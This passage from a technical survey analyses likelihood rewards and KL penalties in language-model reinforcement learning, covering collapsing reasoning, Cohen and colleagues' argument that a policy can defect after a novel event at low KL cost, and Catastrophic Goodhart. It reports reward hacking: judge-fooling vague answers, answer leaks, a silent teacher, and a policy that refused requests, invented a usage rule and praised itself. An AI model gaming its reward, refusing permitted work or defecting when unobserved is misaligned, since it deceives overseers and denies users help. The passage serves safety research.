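The first term changes the reasoning, and the second changes the answer. With the log-probability reward, the second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer. VeriFree multiplies that term by the answer's probability, so it has little effect after bad reasoning.

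Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. The log-probability reward still trains the policy at full weight to write 6 after that reasoning, which they suspect teaches a mismatch between reasoning and answer. If 6 has a probability of 0.01 there, VeriFree gives this training only a hundredth of the weight.

Tang and colleagues found that a small weight on the supervised term worked better for short mathematical answers. They suggest that a large weight makes the policy memorise answers even when its reasoning is poor. Memorisation raises the reward on the training problems without helping on new ones, so the reward can be misleading even though the policy's probabilities are exact.

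### Results on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen. Two of their four datasets have short answers that a program can check, and the other two have mostly long answers. The table shows results for Llama on competition mathematics (MATH). Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always chooses its most probable token, and perplexity measures how well it predicted the reference answers.

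| Training reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 |
| Correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 |
| Average probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 320 |

The log-probability reward did about as well as rewarding correct answers with greedy decoding, but much worse when the model sampled its answers. Qwen showed the same pattern on MATH. The log-probability reward gave 56.8% accuracy with greedy decoding and 44.2% with sampling, compared with 55.9% and 55.4% for rewarding correct answers.

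The lower sampled accuracy can arise without degeneration. Suppose that after similar reasoning, the correct answer is 6 in 60% of problems and 7 in the other 40%. The average log-probability reward is highest when the policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Greedy decoding then always picks 6 and is right 60% of the time, while sampling is right only 52% of the time. The policy that maximizes VeriFree's reward always answers 6, so it is right 60% of the time with either decoding method, but it gives the reference answer zero probability whenever that answer is 7. This fits Kwiatkowski and colleagues' explanation that log-probability training discourages confident wrong answers. Developers can recover most of the lost accuracy by decoding greedily.

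### Why the reasoning disappears before long answers

The results on long answers look more like a collapse. These are the figures for the Llama model on mathematical proofs:

| Training method | Perplexity of reference proofs | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.62 | 474 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |
| Average probability | 3.05 | 9 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 |
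| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The token counts include formatting, which accounts for all five tokens in the last row. The log-probability reward therefore removed nearly all the reasoning, and the model predicted proofs no better than one fine-tuned without reasoning. VeriFree kept its reasoning only because its reward was too small for the policy to learn from. On Alpaca's general instructions, the log-probability reward also cut Llama's reasoning, from 134 tokens to 14. On MATH, the reasoning got shorter early in training but then recovered.

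Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial push to the untrained models. They sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems and found that, for a given problem, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less probable. The correlation was slightly positive when all the proof problems were pooled, but training compares attempts at the same problem, so the negative correlation is the relevant one. It did not appear when they used plain probabilities. The proofs were also more probable directly after the question than after generated reasoning.

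The researchers suggest two reasons why the reasoning does not recover before long answers. Long reasoning may take longer to train, because it is harder to tell which of its many tokens helped. If so, a penalty for short reasoning should have helped, but it did not. Alternatively, a long answer may give the model enough room to work out the solution internally as it writes, while a short answer may need written reasoning first. They did not test this second explanation.

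A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for each token short of a minimum length both kept the reasoning longer, but they also made the reference proofs less probable. When the researchers first trained the model to predict answers that followed its own reasoning, the reasoning settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

### Is vanishing reasoning a failure?

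Reasoning of only a few tokens has almost no content, so it counts as degenerate text, but the model's ability to predict good answers did not decline with it. If reasoning makes the reference answer less probable, removing the reasoning is the correct response to the reward. A proof also contains much of its own reasoning, so the model may have little to work out beforehand.

Training on the reward may still remove reasoning that a developer would want to keep. Suppose that reasoning raises the log-probability of five crucial tokens in a 300-token proof by 2 nats each, but lowers that of the other 295 by 0.05 nats each because they are now further from the question. The total falls by 4.75 nats, so training discourages the reasoning even though it helped with the difficult steps. This would be target mismatch, since the likelihood of one proof depends on its wording as well as its ideas.

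Tang and colleagues did beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs by training models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with JEPO. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs were about ten times as long as their own, so more computing power might prevent the disappearance of reasoning. But when Tang and colleagues removed the supervised term, the 70-billion-parameter model's predictions plateaued at a worse level, so much of the gain came from training directly on the proofs. Both studies measured only the likelihood of reference proofs, which does not show whether the models' own proofs were correct.

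### Garbled reasoning before a good answer

*NOVER* (2025) reports a clearer failure. In some runs the reasoning became overlong and garbled, and in others it shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the problem's subject. Scoring a fixed answer therefore does not prevent degenerate text elsewhere in the response.

In these runs, a separate frozen model q scored the answer, so garbled reasoning can raise q's probability for the answer without making the policy more likely to write it. VeriFree does not have this problem. *NOVER* attributes both failures to a mismatch between the frozen model and the changing policy. If the frozen model assigned the wrong probabilities to what follows the garbled text, the cause would be estimation error on unfamiliar input.

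The formula suggests another explanation for the overlong reasoning. *NOVER* ranks responses by an adjusted perplexity,

exp(−log q(a∣x,z) / (n(1 + log m)))

where n is the answer's length, m is the reasoning's length, and lower values are better. If the answer averages −1 per token, the result is 1.195 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.123 after 2,000. Even if the longer reasoning lowered the average to −1.5, the result would be 1.191, still slightly better than for the shorter reasoning. The adjustment is meant to correct for length, but it pays the policy to write more, even when q's probabilities are accurate.

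Updating the scoring model towards the policy every 100 steps greatly reduced both failures, but the reasoning still occasionally grew too long. *NOVER* then added a bonus for reasoning that was both shorter and better than other attempts, and gave no reward for the answer when the format was wrong. With all these changes, training stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps.

Using another language model as a judge was less reliable. With a lenient judge, a 7-billion-parameter policy learned to give vague answers, and its accuracy on a set of general questions fell from 20.7% to 3.8%, while a policy trained with *NOVER*'s reward reached 36.6%. Another judge, trained to check answers, sometimes finished a calculation that the policy had only started and gave the policy credit for it.

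### Leaks and uninformative rewards

A policy can legitimately state the right answer in its reasoning if it worked the answer out, but not if it is supposed to help another model without solving the task for it. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026), a policy rewrites questions to help a second model reason, and could raise that model's accuracy by including the answer in the question. The method therefore penalises the policy if its rewriting raises the likelihood of the reference answer too much, whereas other methods reward such an increase.

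A policy can also make the reference text more probable in ways that have little to do with the text's content. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) rewards plans that help a frozen model predict the next chapter of a book. A plan might do this merely by making literary prose in general more likely. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a term that lowers the reward if the plan also makes a random chapter from another book more likely. This should cancel some of the benefit of a generic plan, much as a reference model can cancel the effect of an image's background.

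Long reasoning can also make the reward less informative. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) finds that as reasoning gets longer, the answer's probability distinguishes less well between good and bad reasoning, and links this to the reward collapsing during training. GRPO's normalisation would make this worse by magnifying any noise in the shrinking differences between rewards.

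### New subjects and new books

Several studies tested policies on material unlike the data used for this stage of training. Yu and colleagues removed mathematics from their training prompts, yet a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 63.0% to 78.0%. Zhou and colleagues also found gains in mathematics after removing it from training. The underlying language models had presumably seen plenty of mathematics before, so these results are stronger evidence that the training carries over to other subjects than that the reward works on unfamiliar text.

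The wording of the prompt can also matter. When Yu and colleagues tried three prompt templates, RLPR performed consistently, while VeriFree's average accuracy dropped by 8.0 points with one of them.

*NOVER*'s policy did worse than supervised fine-tuning on questions with false premises, such as what a character thought of a conversation they had missed (23.4% against 29.7%). The training data included examples of how to decline such questions, but the policy rarely declined them in its own attempts. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy produces, so a reference answer helps little if the policy never writes reasoning that leads to it.

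The story experiment tested plans for books that the policy had not trained on. Gurung and Lapata gave the maximum reward to any plan that reduced perplexity by at least 2%, which limited the incentive to exploit the frozen scorer. People who worked in creative writing compared the resulting chapters. They preferred a chapter with a trained plan over one with an untrained plan with an estimated probability of 64.7%, based on only about 20 comparisons. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity correlated with the readers' preferences at 0.33, so it was a useful but weak guide to quality.

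The model that fell into repetition was one Gurung and Lapata had fine-tuned directly on about 1,000 chapters. They used the likelihood reward to train only the planner and left the chapter-writing model unchanged, which probably helped keep its prose from degenerating.

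## Does a penalty for leaving the reference model keep the policy on familiar ground?

Gurung and Lapata protected their chapter-writing model by not training it. Developers who do train the writing model usually rely on a KL penalty, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as a guard against errors in the reward model.

### The penalty contains a likelihood reward

Writing out the KL divergence splits the penalised objective into three parts:

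E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[r] + β E_π[log π_ref] + β H(π)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same identity. The middle term rewards text that has a high probability under the reference model, so if the reference model assigns too high a probability to a degenerate text, the penalty for writing it is too small. In the first section's example, a garbled sentence had a true log-probability of −90, but a model assigned it −70. With β = 0.1, the penalty for a policy that always writes this sentence should be 9.0 but is only 7.0.

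The penalty helps even less when the reward is itself the total log-likelihood under the reference model. The objective is then

(1 + β) E_π[log π_ref] + β H(π)

and the best policy is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β. That power is above 1 however large β is, so the reference model's most probable response never becomes less common than it was at the start.

### Why an ideal predictor leaves room for bad behaviour

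Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that even an ideal reference model would have this weakness. Developers would like to keep a policy close to trusted behaviour, such as that of careful people, but they can only measure its distance from a model that predicts such behaviour. The argument has four premises:

1. In a new situation, a careful predictor must give some probability to actions that the trusted people would never take, because it has no data that rule them out.
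2. A policy in training can seek out these actions and make them common.
3. Behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward tends to have a short description.
4. A predictor that favours simple explanations gives simple behaviour more of this leftover probability.

A policy can therefore earn nearly the maximum reward with only a small KL penalty. This is dangerous if the reward is imperfect and near-maximum reward requires bad behaviour.

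The proof uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts the trusted people, another makes the same predictions until some event happens and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. If the event has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well. Suppose the second program needs 20 extra bits of instructions. Once the event happens, the predictor gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Following that behaviour therefore adds at most 20 bits (13.9 nats) of KL divergence, however long it lasts. With β = 0.1, the total penalty is at most 1.39.

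More training data barely helps, because the policy can wait for a simple event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The direction of the divergence matters too. If the trusted people never take some action and the predictor gives it a 1% probability, KL(people‖predictor) is only about 0.01. A policy that copies the predictor has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite. The predictor's 1% is an estimation error, although it comes from reasonable uncertainty rather than poor learning.

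### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which has no chat training. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the policy received these scores as its reward. Mixtral was also the reference model.

A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter once the policy had found a rewarding strategy or so strong that the policy learned nothing. The researchers instead gave the policy a KL budget for each 256-token conversation. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy had earned much less reward than the others.

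The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to reply with nothing, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into each conversation. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole budget trying to ensure silence but could not. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns, after which Mixtral also predicted silence.

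GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the untrained teacher better than the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of cases and better than the 10-nat policy in 84.7%. Doubling the conversation's length with the same budget did not make the policies more normal, since empty turns stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a long response is normal.

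With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, Mixtral overestimated the probability of this behaviour. But they did not check its training data, which may include transcripts with missing turns, and after several empty turns another one really is likely. The experiment is better evidence that degenerate text can incur only a small KL penalty than that estimation error made the penalty small. It also does not test whether high-reward behaviour is generally simple, since silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded.

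*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about training with majority voting. It gives a proof that a policy whose reasoning collapses incurs a KL penalty at least proportional to the reasoning's length. The proof assumes that the policy departs from the reference model at a constant share of positions. That assumption fails in the silent conversations, and it would fail in a repetitive loop that the reference model soon starts to predict.

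### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL penalty can also fail when the reference model's probabilities are exactly right. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the reward itself is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

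Suppose the reference model's responses exceed a reward of t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1, and all the extreme rewards are errors. A policy copies the reference model except that it writes responses with rewards above t more often:

| Threshold t | Reference model's frequency | Policy's frequency | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 200 | 0.13 |
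| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.01% | 20,000 | 0.0027 |

The gain in reward grows while the divergence from the reference model shrinks, yet the policy writes ordinary responses at least 99% of the time and its true quality barely changes. With a lighter tail, where the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, a gain of 200 would require a divergence of at least 195 nats.

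The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. A search for high-scoring strings did find some, but the reference model gave them extremely low probabilities. Writing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the reference model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it cannot rule out worse cases.

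Implicit rewards cannot have heavy upper tails under their own reference model. If a trained model π defines the reward r = β log(π/π_ref), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses is

Σ π_ref(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y) = 1

The probability that the reference model writes a response with a reward above t is therefore at most e^(−t/β). With β = 0.1, that is at most one in 22,000 for a reward above 1.0 and one in 485 million for a reward above 2.0. This bound may not hold if the KL penalty uses a different reference model. A log-likelihood reward can't exceed zero, so it has no upper tail. Self-certainty has no upper limit, and its formula gives no such bound.

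Light tails prevent unlimited gains, but the best policy can still be bad. In the earlier example where DPO moved most of the probability to an unseen response C, the implicit reward of C was only 0.16. Reinforcement learning on that implicit reward with the same β would again produce a policy that writes C 96% of the time. Halving the penalty would raise this to 99.9%. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with light tails, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, but only if the errors are independent of quality, and errors that favour loops or empty replies are not independent of it.

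### What the penalty does in practice

One argument for the penalty is that its entropy term discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single response. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work in which maximising a reward made text less fluent and more repetitive, in tasks from translation to writing code. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* adds that the optimal policy under the penalty gives every response some probability. This is a weak guarantee, because such a policy could still write one response 99.99% of the time.

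GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the entropy term has little effect when β is small. With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 22,000. If two responses have equal rewards, their odds stay the same as under the reference model, whatever β is. So if a loop and a good answer both pass a faulty check, and the reference model is ten times as likely to write the loop, the optimal policy will be too. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good responses that the reference model rarely writes, which improved diversity without lowering quality in their tests. Developers would still need a reward that distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

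A moderate penalty can help when the reference model is better than the model training would otherwise produce. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a penalty keeps outputs varied if the base model is reasonably capable, with some loss of training accuracy. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had reduced reward hacking below the base model's level. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Yoon and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which a stronger penalty restored answer quality but removed most of the gain in satisfied constraints.

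The reference model can also be too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept a reference policy's average action fixed and reduced the spread of its predictions. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and the training updates became very large, and performance fell. The penalty can therefore do as much harm when the reference model underestimates the probability of good behaviour as when it overestimates the probability of bad behaviour.

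Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used KL penalties, but some developers have since dropped them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues left the penalty out because it had not improved performance. One of their policies learned to refuse requests, invent a usage rule to justify the refusal, and praise its own decision. Other language models rated these responses highly. The text was fluent, so it is unclear how much a penalty would have helped. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that KL penalties mostly keep individual sentences natural and do little to restrain a model's longer-term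 plans.

### Stronger penalties and pessimism

Some researchers have tried penalties that grow faster for responses the reference model rarely writes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, so it is closely related to the chi-squared penalty described earlier. For the three policies in the table above, the order-2 divergence is 9.2, 13.8 and 18.4 nats, so it rises as the extreme responses get rarer under the reference model, whereas KL falls.

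They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a small reward model's scores and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to a power between 6 and 10. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The pattern was similar when a policy searched for nonsensical token sequences that a reward model overrated. All the penalties had the same weight, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

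Rényi divergence also depends on the reference model's probabilities, so it does not solve the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe. The penalty for the simple behaviour, which has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, is still at most 13.9 nats.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model to a pessimistic predictor, which considers several plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an empty reply probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%, the predictor uses 0.001%. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If one of the models is the true one, a policy that stays close to this predictor is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the trusted behaviour. Nobody can compute the exact version, and Cohen and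 colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ordinary ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic. Language models trained on similar text may all overrate the same loop, in which case taking the lowest probability would not correct the error.

Pessimism can apply to the reward instead. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward from a distribution of possible rewards for each response:

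r_cautious = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

A smaller τ means more caution. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the adjusted reward is μ − s²/(2τ). With τ = 0.5, a response with an expected reward of 1.0 has an adjusted reward of 0.99 if s is 0.1, but zero if s is 1.0.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that ordinary DPO lacks this caution because it treats an estimated reward as exact, and proposes a pessimistic version. The uncertainty must differ between responses to the same prompt to affect the DPO loss. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) includes a derivation in which the uncertainty term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the loss, just as Z(x) does.

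Pessimism works best against missing coverage, because models trained on the same comparisons can disagree about a response that those comparisons don't settle. It would help much less with target mismatch, because every good language model may agree that a loop will continue, and that agreement would make the reward look certain.
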